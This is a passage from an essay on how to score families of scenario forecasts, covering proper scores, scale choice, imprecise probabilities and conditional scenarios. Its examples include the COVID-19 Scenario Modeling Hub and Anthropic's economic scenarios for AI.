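The CRPS needs no smoothing, but it depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose two families of scenarios forecast the time horizon, in working hours, of the best AI system two years ahead. The cautious family has 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours, the bold one has 12, 16, 20 and 24, and the outcome is 9.

| Scale | Cautious family | Bold family |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.88 | 6.50 |
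| Doublings (logarithm to base 2) | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The cautious family is much better when measured in hours, but the bold one is slightly better when measured in doublings. This is because a forecast can be too low by at most 9 hours but too high by any number of hours, so a linear scale penalizes underestimates of a growing quantity lightly. Switching from hours to doublings also reverses the ranking under the fair scores.

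Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, discuss the choice for epidemics, which also grow exponentially. They show that errors on a logarithmic scale roughly correspond to relative errors and measure how well a forecast captured the average growth rate. They compared the two scales on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths by seven models in 32 European locations. The models usually ranked much the same on both scales for a single forecast, but the ranking changed when they averaged scores over many forecasts, because large outbreaks dominate the average on a linear scale. The logarithmic scale penalized models more for missing the start of a wave and less for missing the downturn after a peak. The combined forecast of all the teams came first on both scales.

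The choice of scale depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Absolute error matters to a grid operator, who has to supply terawatt-hours, while someone who wants to know whether the issuer understood the pace of AI progress should probably use the logarithmic scale. The evaluator should choose the scale before the outcome is known and convert the members and the outcome before scoring. Taking logarithms of the finished scores instead makes them improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues overconfident models then scored best. Zeros have no logarithm, so evaluators usually add a small constant to every value, but the constant affects how much small values count.

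An advantage of the logarithmic score is that differences in it do not depend on the scale. This helps less with scenarios, because smoothing them does depend on the scale. Curves of equal width in hours don't have equal width in doublings.

### Paths and several quantities

Scoring each date or quantity separately cannot show whether the members combine them sensibly. The energy score extends the CRPS by treating each member as a point in a space with one dimension per date or quantity:

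ES = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Dividing by N(N − 1) again gives a fair version. If the quantities have different scales, the evaluator should standardise them first, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) advises. The figures used for this should come from data available at publication, because dividing by the later outcome can make a score improper.

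The variogram score looks only at differences between pairs of components:

VS = Σₐ Σ_b w_ab (|yₐ − y_b|^p − (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢₐ − xᵢ_b|^p)²

Here a and b are two dates or quantities, w_ab is the weight the evaluator gives to the pair, and p is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. For a path, the score compares how much the outcome changed between two dates with how much the members changed on average.

Two families might each contain four scenarios for AI adoption in manufacturing and services. In one family the sectors move together, with scenarios at (20, 20), (40, 40), (60, 60) and (80, 80) per cent. In the other they move in opposite directions, with scenarios at (20, 80), (40, 60), (60, 40) and (80, 20) per cent. Each sector has the same four values in both families, so no score for a single sector can distinguish the families.

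| Outcome | Score | Sectors together | Sectors opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (64, 68) | Energy | 15.1 | 19.8 |
| (64, 68) | Variogram, p = 0.5 | 8.0 | 33.8 |

Both scores are better for the family in which the sectors move together, but the variogram score shows a much clearer difference. However, the variogram score depends only on the gap between the sectors. If the outcome is (4, 8) instead, the gap is still 4 points, so the first family's variogram score stays at 8.0 even though nearly all its values are now much too high. The family's energy score rises to 44.6.

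*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) tested the scores on eight statistical models of financial markets, each forecasting eight prices or rates at once. Each model in turn generated the "true" outcomes, and the study checked whether it could be identified from the scores. In one test, a wrong model scored better than the true one on 31 or 32 per cent of individual outcomes, depending on the type of market, under the variogram score with p = 0.5. The figure was around 40 per cent under the energy score and the variogram score with p = 1, and at least 50 per cent under the variogram score with p = 2. Even average scores over 100 outcomes were sometimes better for a slightly wrong model.

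They also cite an earlier finding that the energy score changes by only 7 per cent when a forecast has zero correlation and the true correlation is perfect. But Ziel and Berk, whom they also cite, found that the energy score performed best in their simulations. The variogram score depends on the members only through average differences, so families that differ in other respects can get the same score.

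For a scenario family, it makes sense to report the CRPS for each quantity alongside both joint scores. If one relationship between quantities matters, such as the rise in adoption between 2027 and 2030, a simpler option is to calculate that rise for every member and score the results with the CRPS.

### Comparison with a reference family

A CRPS of 8.44 points means little without a simple reference family to compare it with. Extrapolating a trend and adding past errors is a good way to make one:

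1. Fit a trend to the data available at publication and extend it to the target date.
2. Pretend to stand at earlier dates, make the same kind of extrapolation over the same number of years, and record how far the outcomes were from it.
3. Add each of these errors to the current extrapolation. Each result is one member.
4. Score this family in the same way as the scenarios.

Suppose the trend leads to 40 per cent adoption in 2030, and earlier outcomes were 15 and 5 points below the extrapolation and 5 and 20 points above it. The reference family is then 25, 35, 45 and 60 per cent. For the outcome of 50 per cent, its CRPS is 6.56 and its fair CRPS is 4.17. Forecasters often express the comparison with the scenarios as a skill score, which is 1 minus the scenarios' score divided by the reference's. Here it is −0.29 for the plain score and −0.20 for the fair one, and the negative values mean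 that the reference did better.

The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook* contains a reference projection and several alternative scenarios. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) scored the scenarios in the outlooks from 2003 to 2014, except 2009, for 18 quantities, such as gas prices and electricity sales. It compared them mainly with a normal curve centred on the agency's reference projection, with a width based on its past errors. The curve scored significantly better than the scenarios for all 18 quantities. For gas prices and electricity sales, the scenarios scored only marginally better than the reference projection alone.

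The agency could answer that such scenarios typically aren't meant to reflect probabilities. It also, in effect, ranked its scenarios by calling one of them the reference. But the result shows that readers who used the scenarios to measure uncertainty would have done better to use the agency's record of errors.

The choice of reference forecast matters too. Kaack and colleagues found that repeating the last known value beat the reference projection for 10 of the 18 quantities, partly because trends changed during the test years in ways that favored this method. A linear trend was significantly better for eight quantities, but only when they chose the length of the fitted period to suit those years. Nobody could have made that choice in advance, so a fair reference forecast needs a rule fixed at publication.

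### The objection that the issuer never accepted equal weights

An issuer that declined to give probabilities can reasonably object that a CRPS based on weights of 1/N tests a forecast the issuer did not make.

The complaint matters because the weights can change which family scores better. Suppose a reader treats the 20 and 30 per cent adoption scenarios as two versions of one slow future and gives them 1/6 each, with 1/3 each for the other two. The family's CRPS then falls from 8.44 to 6.39, slightly better than the reference family's 6.56.

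Like scenario issuers, weather forecasters seldom say how they want people to interpret their ensembles. Ferro therefore recommends giving up the search for the correct interpretation and testing the ensemble under the interpretations that matter to its users. If readers are likely to treat the members alike, the evaluator can score how well a user would have done by giving every member the same weight, and should describe the result that way. For example, the evaluator could report that "a reader who weighted the four scenarios equally would have done worse than one who extended the trend", which holds whatever the issuer intended. It would be unfair to report that the issuer's forecast was worse than the trend, because the issuer may not have intended equal weights.

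This reply works only if such users exist. A company that averages an investment's return across four scenarios is one, even if it never writes down a probability. A ministry that checks whether its plan would survive in every scenario is not, because it never weighs one scenario against another, so the CRPS is the wrong measure for that use.

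## Scoring the family without assigning probabilities

Many issuers claim only that nobody can rule out their scenarios. An evaluator then has no weights with which to calculate the CRPS, but can still compare the outcome with the family's range. For the family that puts the share of companies using AI agents in 2030 at 20, 30, 45 and 70 per cent, the evaluator can check whether the actual share falls between 20 and 70 per cent and, if not, how far outside that range it is.

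### Making width cost something

Coverage is a poor score on its own, because an issuer can always improve it by widening the range. Forecasts of yes-or-no events have the same problem when forecasters may give a lower and an upper probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines such forecasts as imprecisely calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If a forecaster gives ten events probabilities of 0.2 to 0.5 each, between two and five of them must happen for the forecasts to meet this definition. A forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0 to 1 meets it regardless of how many happen.

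The interval score prevents this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing it:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the range)

Here l and u are the ends of the range, the distance is zero if the outcome lies inside, and α is the stated chance that it lies outside. A lower score is better. The factor 2/α means that forecasters do best by reporting the range that leaves a chance of α/2 on each side. Raising u by one point always adds one point to the score for width, and it subtracts 2/α points whenever the outcome is above the new u. These changes balance on average when the chance of an outcome above u is α/2. The same reasoning applies at the lower end.

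The issuer of an unranked family hasn't stated α, the probability that the outcome falls outside the range. An evaluator could derive it by assuming exchangeability, under which this happens two times in five for a family of four members. With α = 0.4, each percentage point by which the outcome misses the range adds 5 to the score. An outcome of 50 per cent is inside the range, so it scores 50, the range's width. An outcome of 80 per cent misses by 10 points and scores 50 + 5 × 10 = 100.

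But this brings back an assumption the issuer never made, and the result depends heavily on it. The table also includes the reference family from the previous section, which ranges from 25 to 60 per cent.

| α | Cost of each point of miss | Scenarios, outcome 80 | Scenarios, outcome 62 | Reference, outcome 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 450 | 50 | 115 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 250 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 150 | 50 | 55 |
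| 0.4 | 5 | 100 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 90 | 50 | 43 |

For an outcome of 80, the scenarios' score varies by a factor of five depending on α. For an outcome of 62, the ranking also depends on α. The reference misses by 2 points but is 15 points narrower, so it scores better if the penalty for each point of miss is less than 7.5 points of width, which means an α above about 0.27.

Without a stated α, how heavily to penalize a miss is a matter of preference. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied these preferences in the 1990s and described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their experiments, people often preferred a narrow range that just missed the right answer to a very wide one that contained it. Issuers who want to please such readers have a reason to publish narrower ranges than they believe in.

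### Which ranges can be scored consistently

The interval score also assumes that the outcome is as likely to fall below the range as above it. *Forecast evaluation of quantiles, prediction intervals, and other set-valued functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2021) shows that no score accepts every range with the right coverage.

They distinguish two ways of answering a question that has several correct answers. A selective forecast gives one, and an exhaustive forecast gives all of them. Suppose the four adoption scenarios were equally likely and the only ones possible. Every value from 30 to 45 per cent would then be a median, and each would have the lowest possible expected absolute error, 16.25 points. Absolute error therefore works for scoring selective forecasts of the median.

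Their main theorem is that, under mild conditions, a question can have a strictly consistent score for one kind of forecast or the other, but not both. A score is strictly consistent if correct forecasts, and only those, get the best expected score. Since the median has such a score for selective forecasts, no score can reward a forecaster for giving exactly the set from 30 to 45.

The situation is reversed for ranges with a given coverage. If every outcome between 0 and 100 per cent were equally likely, any range 60 points wide would have 60 per cent coverage, whether it ran from 0 to 60 or from 30 to 90. A strictly consistent score exists for a forecast that lists all the ranges with at least the given coverage, so none can exist for a forecast that gives just one. Fissler and colleagues prove that there is no strictly consistent score for the shortest such range either, whether the forecast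 gives one or lists all that tie.

An issuer who wants a scorable range has to specify what its ends mean, for example that they are the 20th and 80th percentiles. An evaluator can then use the interval score with α = 0.4. If the issuer states only the coverage, an evaluator can still check it over many families by counting how often the outcome falls inside the range. But this count can't rank two issuers who both have the right coverage.

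### Why sets of probabilities have no ideal score

A more flexible kind of forecast might suit an issuer who declines to give probabilities. Asked whether more than half of companies will use AI agents in 2030, the issuer could answer with a range of probabilities, such as 0.05 to 0.95. Statisticians and philosophers call this an imprecise probability. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield gives the example of a mystery coin. You know only that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Defenders of imprecise probabilities think that answering 0.5 would claim too much, since 0.5 is also the right answer for a coin known to be fair.

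A good score would give someone who holds such a range a reason to report it. Several proofs show that no single number can do this under fairly natural assumptions. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, makes three:

- Accuracy is a number from 0 to 1.
- For single probabilities, it behaves normally. Full confidence in the truth gets 1, full confidence in a falsehood gets 0, and a small change in the probability makes only a small difference.
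- No other state of belief ever dominates a probability or a set of probabilities, where dominating means being more accurate in one case and at least as accurate in every other.

For any range of probabilities for heads, there is a single probability p that is exactly as accurate as the range if the coin lands heads, because a single probability's accuracy moves from 0 to 1 without jumping as the probability rises from 0 to 1. If p and the range differed in accuracy when the coin landed tails, one would dominate the other, which the third assumption rules out. They are therefore equally accurate either way, so someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the range to p.

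Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had already proved a similar result for forecasts in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011). They showed that no continuous score consisting of a single number is strictly proper for probability ranges. Under a strictly proper score, the honest report is the forecaster's only best one. For example, one version of the Brier score penalises a report of p to q by (1 − q)² if the event happens and by p² if it doesn't, so the more favourable end of the range always counts. A report of 0 to 1 then always gets a perfect score of 0, which is the same problem that coverage has.

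Charging for width doesn't solve it. Compare a report of 0.25 to 0.75 with a flat 0.5:

| Cost of width | Report of 0.25 to 0.75 | Report of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

These penalties are the same whether or not the event happens. When the penalty for width is 1 (the case that Seidenfeld and colleagues work out), a forecaster who holds the range scores better by reporting 0.5. When it is 0.25, a forecaster who holds 0.5 scores better by reporting the range. In between, the two reports tie and neither forecaster has a reason to report honestly.

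In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler list the assumptions behind a slightly more general version of this result and ask which one to give up. One assumption is that inaccuracy is a number. Another, which they call strict immodesty, is that rational people regard only their own state of belief as rational. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends imprecise beliefs, would give up the first. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to weaken the second, so that people must regard their own beliefs as rational but may regard other beliefs as rational too. For a scenario issuer, an honest range would then earn the best score, but so would some other reports. Under a different definition, *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that any proper score for sets of probabilities must give every forecast the same score, which makes it useless.

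Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by using two numbers, a lower and an upper probability, and scoring each separately. The penalty for reporting a lower probability of x is (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 + x² if it doesn't. If the true chance is P, the expected penalty is 1 + x² − 2xP, which is largest when P is lowest. A cautious forecaster, who judges each report by its worst expected penalty, therefore does best by setting x to the lowest probability in her range. A mirror-image penalty does the same for the upper probability.

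The two scores work only if the evaluator keeps them separate. If he adds them, a forecaster whose honest forecast is the range 0 to 1 gets a total of 2, which she could reduce to 1.5 by reporting 0.5 instead. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore compare forecasts on one score first and use the other only to break ties.

### Scoring through a decision

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that a set of probabilities can be evaluated only in relation to a decision and a model of where the data come from. In their approach, someone who uses such a set as a forecast chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The forecast's score is the user's actual loss from that action.

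They assume that the data come from a set of probabilities, like tosses of a coin whose bias keeps changing. They then judge each forecast by its worst expected score over that set, and prove that no forecast does better than the true set. This is a weak form of properness, because for any decision a single probability sometimes does just as well. But every forecast that really differs from the true set does strictly worse than it for at least one decision.

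The power lines from the second section show how this can happen. They cost 10 million pounds and prevent a loss of 100 million if use reaches 50 TWh. Suppose the forecast chance of that is 5 to 30 per cent. A cautious planner uses the 30 per cent figure and builds the lines. Now suppose an equally cautious investor can spend 10 million on a plant that earns 100 million if use reaches 50 TWh and nothing otherwise. He uses the 5 per cent figure and doesn't invest. No single probability would lead to both decisions, because both would spend the money if the chance were above 10 per cent and neither would if it were below.

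A good score in this sense doesn't guarantee a trustworthy forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson compare the forecaster to an insurer who has to set a fair price for the user's losses, and call a forecast calibrated if that price would be right in the long run. They show that the price based on the best-scoring forecast can be too low.

Their method carries over to scenarios fairly easily. If an issuer claims only that each member is possible, any probability distribution over the members is allowed, so the worst expected loss is the loss under the worst member. A cautious user therefore prepares for that member. Suppose a grid planner in the invented country pays 1 million pounds for each TWh of capacity and loses 5 million for each TWh of demand that she can't meet. She builds 50 TWh if she uses the four paths, which end at 20 to 50 TWh, and 52.5 TWh if she uses the simple reference range from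 the first section, which goes up to 52.5 TWh.

| Actual use | Planner's loss with the paths | Planner's loss with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 34 TWh | £50 million | £52.5 million |
| 60 TWh | £100 million | £90 million |

Here the planner's own situation determines the penalty for a miss, so the evaluator doesn't need to invent an α. The drawback is that the score tests only the part of the family that matters to this planner. For example, the table would be the same if path A had ended at 5 TWh.

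Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, describes a forecaster's opinion by the bets they find acceptable. His scores average the error of making false judgements about bets and the error of failing to make true ones. Similarly, a narrow scenario family excludes futures that may happen, while a wide one includes futures that could have been ruled out. But an average needs a weight for each error, and an unranked family doesn't provide these weights.

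### A scorecard for possibilities

Possibility theory offers a way to describe the claim more directly. It gives each outcome a degree of possibility from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (entirely plausible), and these degrees needn't add up to 1. Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, proposes five measures for forecasts of this kind. Four of them use degrees rescaled so that the highest is 1:

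- Depth of truth is the rescaled possibility of the category that occurred.
- Diffuseness is the average rescaled possibility over all the categories.
- Support margin is depth of truth minus diffuseness.
- Conditional necessity is 1 minus the highest rescaled possibility among the categories that did not occur.
- Ignorance is 1 minus the highest possibility before rescaling, and represents how much the forecaster admits to not knowing.

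Lawson illustrates them with three invented forecasts for the US Storm Prediction Center's risk categories, which are, from lowest to highest, none, marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate and high.

| | Sharp and correct | Hedged and correct | Sharp and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibilities, from none to high | 0, 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.40, 0.55, 0.30, 0 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05, 0, 0, 0 |
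| What occurred | Moderate | Enhanced | Moderate |
| Depth of truth | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diffuseness | 0.222 | 0.439 | 0.196 |
| Support margin | 0.778 | 0.561 | −0.196 |
| Conditional necessity | 0.833 | 0.273 | 0 |
| Ignorance | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The first two forecasts favoured the right category, but the second was explicitly vaguer. The third was almost as confident as the first but gave the actual outcome no possibility.

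For an unranked family, the scorecard reduces to coverage and width, measured in categories. Every category that contains a member gets the same possibility, and the rest get 0. Depth of truth then measures coverage, with 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and diffuseness measures width as the share of categories that contain a member. Conditional necessity is 0 whenever the members occupy more than one category. Ignorance cannot be given a value unless the issuer says how much may be missing from the family.

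The choice of categories can decide the result. If the evaluator divides adoption into five categories of 20 points, the scenarios at 20, 30, 45 and 70 per cent occupy three. An outcome of 50 per cent falls into one of these, so the support margin is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With ten categories of 10 points, the scenarios occupy four, none of which includes 50, and the margin is −0.4. The evaluator could also count the empty categories between members as possible, but that restores the range. The scorecard also doesn't measure how far an outcome is from the scenarios, because it treats categories as unordered. With five categories, outcomes of 80 and 100 per cent get the same margin of −0.6.

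The support margin has one advantage over coverage: a family that occupies every category always scores 0. But it implicitly sets a threshold for what counts as possible. With five categories, including one more always raises diffuseness by 0.2, but raises depth of truth by 1 only if that category occurs. An issuer who wanted a high margin would therefore leave out every category with less than a 20 per cent chance of occurring, including most of the surprises that scenario planners care about.

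Lawson says it remains an open question whether the scorecard is proper. He also converts possibilities into probabilities to use the logarithmic score, but for an unranked family the conversion would give equal weights to the occupied categories, the assumption the evaluator wanted to avoid.

### Reporting several numbers

Since no single score is defensible here, I would report the width of the range and the size of any miss separately, with the same two numbers for a reference family. If one range is both narrower and closer to the outcome, or equal on one count and better on the other, it wins whatever a miss costs. Otherwise the evaluator can report how much a miss would have to cost for the wider range to be better. For the adoption scenarios, whose range is 50 points wide, and the reference, whose range is 35, the results are:

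| Outcome | Scenarios miss by | Reference misses by | Scenarios are better if a point of miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Never better |
| 62% | 0 | 2 | 7.5 points of width |
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 1.5 points of width |

The last column serves the same purpose as the 10 per cent threshold for the power lines. Readers don't have to agree on how many points of extra width are as bad as one point of miss, only on whether the number is above or below the figure given. For an outcome of 80, most would probably accept that a point of miss is worse than 1.5 points of extra width. For an outcome of 62, they might well disagree, and the evaluator should then leave the comparison open.

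If the evaluator knows who will use the family and for what decision, they can also report the loss from preparing for the worst member, as for the grid planner. If the family covers several quantities, it is better to report these numbers for each quantity than to average them, because percentage points of adoption and TWh of electricity have no common unit.

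## Families that depend on policies or assumptions

All the scores so far compare the outcome directly with the members. This is an unfair test of a conditional scenario, which describes only what would follow if certain assumptions held. A scenario might project 20,000 hospital admissions next winter if 70 per cent of people are vaccinated. If only 60 per cent are, the projection doesn't apply. In a family of conditional scenarios, at most one set of assumptions comes close to being met, and often none does, so most members are never tested directly.

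### Two errors that can cancel

Suppose a health ministry publishes two scenarios for winter admissions, one with 50 per cent vaccination and one with 70 per cent. Vaccination reaches 60 per cent and hospitals admit 40,000 people. The table shows admissions in thousands at each vaccination level, both as projected by two models the ministry might have used and as they would really be.

| Vaccination | Model A | Model B | Reality |
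|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (scenario) | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 60% (what happened) | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 70% (scenario) | 20 | 15 | 30 |

The ministry can observe only one number in the last column, the 40 in the middle row.

With model A, the 50 per cent scenario gives exactly the right number of admissions, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The model was 10,000 too low, since there would have been 50,000 admissions at 50 per cent vaccination. Vaccination was then higher than the scenario assumed, which prevented 10,000 admissions. In the 70 per cent scenario the two errors add up, and the scenario misses by 20,000. A reader would praise one scenario and blame the other, although the model was equally wrong in both.

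Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, separate the two errors like this:

scenario's result − outcome = (scenario's result − what its assumptions would have led to) + (what its assumptions would have led to − outcome)

The first bracket is the error in the link from assumptions to results, and the second is the effect of wrong assumptions. They suggest adding the absolute values of the two so that they can't cancel. Each of model A's scenarios then has a total error of 20,000.

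They argue that the error in the link matters most, because people base decisions on what the model shows under the assumed conditions. Measuring this error only under the conditions that occurred is not enough. Models A and B both underestimate admissions by 10,000 at 60 per cent vaccination. But raising vaccination from 50 to 70 per cent prevents 20,000 admissions in model A, which is correct, and 30,000 in model B. Model A would help a ministry decide whether to pay for a vaccination campaign, but model B would mislead it by overstating the benefit.

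### Estimating the error in the link

Howerton and Lessler compare three approaches. The simplest is to score only the scenarios whose assumptions turned out close to reality, as if they were ordinary forecasts. The evaluator has to set a limit on how far the assumptions can be from reality. If the limit in the example is 5 percentage points, no scenario qualifies. If it is 10, both do, and model A looks perfect in one and terrible in the other. A strict limit may therefore leave nothing to score, while a loose one penalizes the model for wrong assumptions. The scores also provide little information about the scenarios that were far from reality.

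An evaluator with many cases, such as 50 regions with different vaccination rates, can model the errors instead:

1. Rerun the model for each region with the vaccination rate that the region actually reached.
2. Subtract the region's actual admissions from the result. This is the error in the link under the conditions that occurred.
3. Fit a curve that relates these errors to the vaccination rate.
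4. Read off the errors at 50 and 70 per cent.

This requires an honest rerun by people who know the outcome and may be tempted to improve the model. To prevent this, the modellers could publish in advance a simplified copy of the model that gives a result for any vaccination rate. Another weakness is that if each model has its own curve, the curves can imply different outcomes for the same vaccination rate. One curve might imply that 50 per cent vaccination would have led to 50,000 admissions, and another might imply 45,000.

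The remaining approach estimates the missing outcomes. The evaluator fits a curve to the regions' actual admissions and vaccination rates, adjusting for other differences between regions, and uses it to estimate how many admissions there would have been at 50 and 70 per cent vaccination. The evaluator then compares the scenarios with these estimates to get their errors, without rerunning any model. The estimates can be wrong if regions with high vaccination rates differ from the others in ways the curve leaves out, such as having older populations. The approach works better for simple quantities, such as a season's total, than for weekly figures.

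Howerton and Lessler tested all three approaches on simulated epidemics in 50 locations, where they could calculate what would have happened under any assumption. The scenarios assumed 30 and 50 per cent vaccination, and the actual rates varied randomly between the two. Scoring the closest scenario gave biased estimates of the error in both scenarios, and the bias was worse in locations where vaccination was further from the assumed rate. The other two approaches were more accurate and estimated the average error about equally well. A statistical test found no significant difference between the true and estimated errors in 14 of 20 comparisons for modelling the errors, and in 10 of 20 for estimating the missing outcomes.

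These conditions were favourable. The curves could use each location's true rate of contagion, which nobody would know in practice, and estimating the missing outcomes worked badly without that rate. The models being tested also had nearly the same structure as the simulated reality, and there were no measurement errors.

Howerton and Lessler recommend estimating the missing outcomes in most cases, although modelling the errors did slightly better in the test. They prefer estimation mainly because it needs no rerun and can use established methods of causal inference. They would model the errors where the models capture effects that a statistical curve might miss, such as herd immunity, and use both approaches where possible. They would rarely score only the closest scenarios.

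### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The largest evaluation of this kind, however, scored only the closest scenarios. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub brought together teams that projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to a year ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined the hub's first 16 rounds, from February 2021 to November 2022, and scored the 14 that had been released. Of the remaining two, one was for practice and the Omicron variant made the other obsolete before publication. Each round had four scenarios, usually made by combining two levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant.

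They first tested the assumptions separately from the projections. Data existed for 19 of the factors, and for 14 of these the actual value lay between the two assumed levels. Where the scenarios gave weekly figures, a factor counted if its value lay between the levels in at least half of the weeks. But in 7 of the 14 rounds of projections, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

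To test the link, they selected "plausible scenario-weeks". They dropped all weeks after an unanticipated variant reached half of the country's infections, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. For each remaining week, they kept the scenario whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were closest to the data, or two scenarios if they couldn't tell which was closer. This left 31 per cent of all combinations of scenario and week.

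The hub combined the teams' projections into one distribution for each scenario. The table shows how these distributions scored in the selected weeks. It uses the weighted interval score, which combines interval scores for several ranges and approximates the CRPS. A ratio below 1 means the hub did better.

| | Cases | Admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
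| Hub's score divided by that of a "no change" baseline | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Hub's score divided by that of forecasts four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Howerton and colleagues describe the coverage as near its target, which seems generous, since outcomes fell outside the interval about four times as often as they should have. Still, the individual models were far worse, with a typical coverage of 40 to 42 per cent. The hub clearly beat the baseline, which assumes that the numbers stay at their current level. It did worse than the four-week forecasts, but these could use much more recent data for most of the period. The hub also had an advantage, because its scenarios were selected after the event, while its rivals had only one attempt.

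Some rounds show which of the two errors occurred. In two rounds before the Delta wave, the scenarios bracketed Delta's transmissibility, the main assumption, but the projections missed the wave's timing and size, so the link was wrong. Likely reasons include vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and changes in people's behaviour. In the first two Omicron rounds, the assumptions bracketed the real values and the projections were good, beating the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions.

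Some projections also seem to have been accurate only because errors cancelled. If the links were sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 combinations of round and quantity. In the other 18, projections from less realistic scenarios or from weeks after an unanticipated variant scored better. This supports Howerton and Lessler's later warning against relying on the closest scenarios. The hub's evaluators had already suggested rerunning the models with the actual conditions.

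### Anthropic's economic scenarios

The same distinction applies to a family of scenarios from the AI company Anthropic. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built one model of the US economy and ran it with three sets of assumptions about AI in 2030. The first three rows below are assumptions and the rest are results.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
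|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above a path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP, if 2024 is 100 | 114.5 | 122.1 | 149.3 |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and says that nobody can rule out any of them today, which is the non-exclusion reading.

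An evaluator in 2030 could check the assumptions first. Korinek and colleagues say that each one is potentially measurable, but measuring them may be difficult. For example, they estimate that AI affects 14 per cent of tasks and that people use it for a tenth of these, so that about 1.4 per cent of tasks are done with AI in mid-2026. The 14 per cent comes from data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The tenth is a judgement based on surveys in which 18 per cent of firms used AI, but probably for few of their tasks. The evaluator should therefore decide well before 2030 how to measure each assumption.

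The next step is to rerun the model with the measured values. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is an interactive version that lets anyone set the main assumptions, so outsiders could do this without relying on the company. They would need to save a copy now, because Anthropic plans to revise the current version, 1.0. They could then compare the rerun's results with published figures for unemployment, wages and labour's share of income. Because there is only one US economy, they couldn't fit a curve across many cases as in the vaccination example. They would learn how wrong the link was under the conditions that occurred, but not under those of the three scenarios.

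Checking GDP alone could be misleading. Korinek and colleagues describe a run in which AI advances as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, and capital is in short supply. GDP is 7.2 per cent above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3 per cent. Yet total labour income falls by 4.3 per cent of GDP, whereas in the substantial scenario it rises slightly.

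The rerun also depends on what counts as an assumption. The three scenarios share a setting for how quickly the wages of office and professional workers adjust. In the extreme scenario, these workers' unemployment is 17.9 per cent and their wages are 11.5 per cent below the path without AI. With fully flexible wages, unemployment would be 2.6 per cent and wages would be 42 per cent below that path. AI might advance as in the extreme scenario while wages collapse and unemployment stays low. In that case, the model was wrong if the speed of wage adjustment is part of it. If the speed is an assumption, the evaluator should change it and rerun the model. Howerton and Lessler recommend settling such questions when designing the scenarios, so that nobody can use them later to improve the score.

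### The path without AI

The headline results, GDP 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 per cent higher than it would be without AI, can't be checked directly. People already use AI throughout the American economy, and nobody can rerun the same years without it. Another country couldn't serve as a comparison, because it would also use AI or trade with countries that do. Korinek and colleagues assume that GDP would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, from 100 in 2024 to 112.7 in 2030.

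A small error in that assumption can matter more than AI does. Without any effect from AI, the economy would reach the modest scenario's 114.5 if it grew by about 2.3 per cent a year instead of 2. An evaluator who observes 114.5 therefore can't tell a modest effect of AI from slightly faster growth for other reasons. Reaching the substantial scenario's GDP without AI would take growth of about 3.3 per cent a year, which is less likely but not absurd. Reaching the extreme scenario's GDP would take about 6.7 per cent, far above even the 4.7 per cent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. An evaluator who observed that GDP could therefore conclude that something like the extreme scenario had happened.

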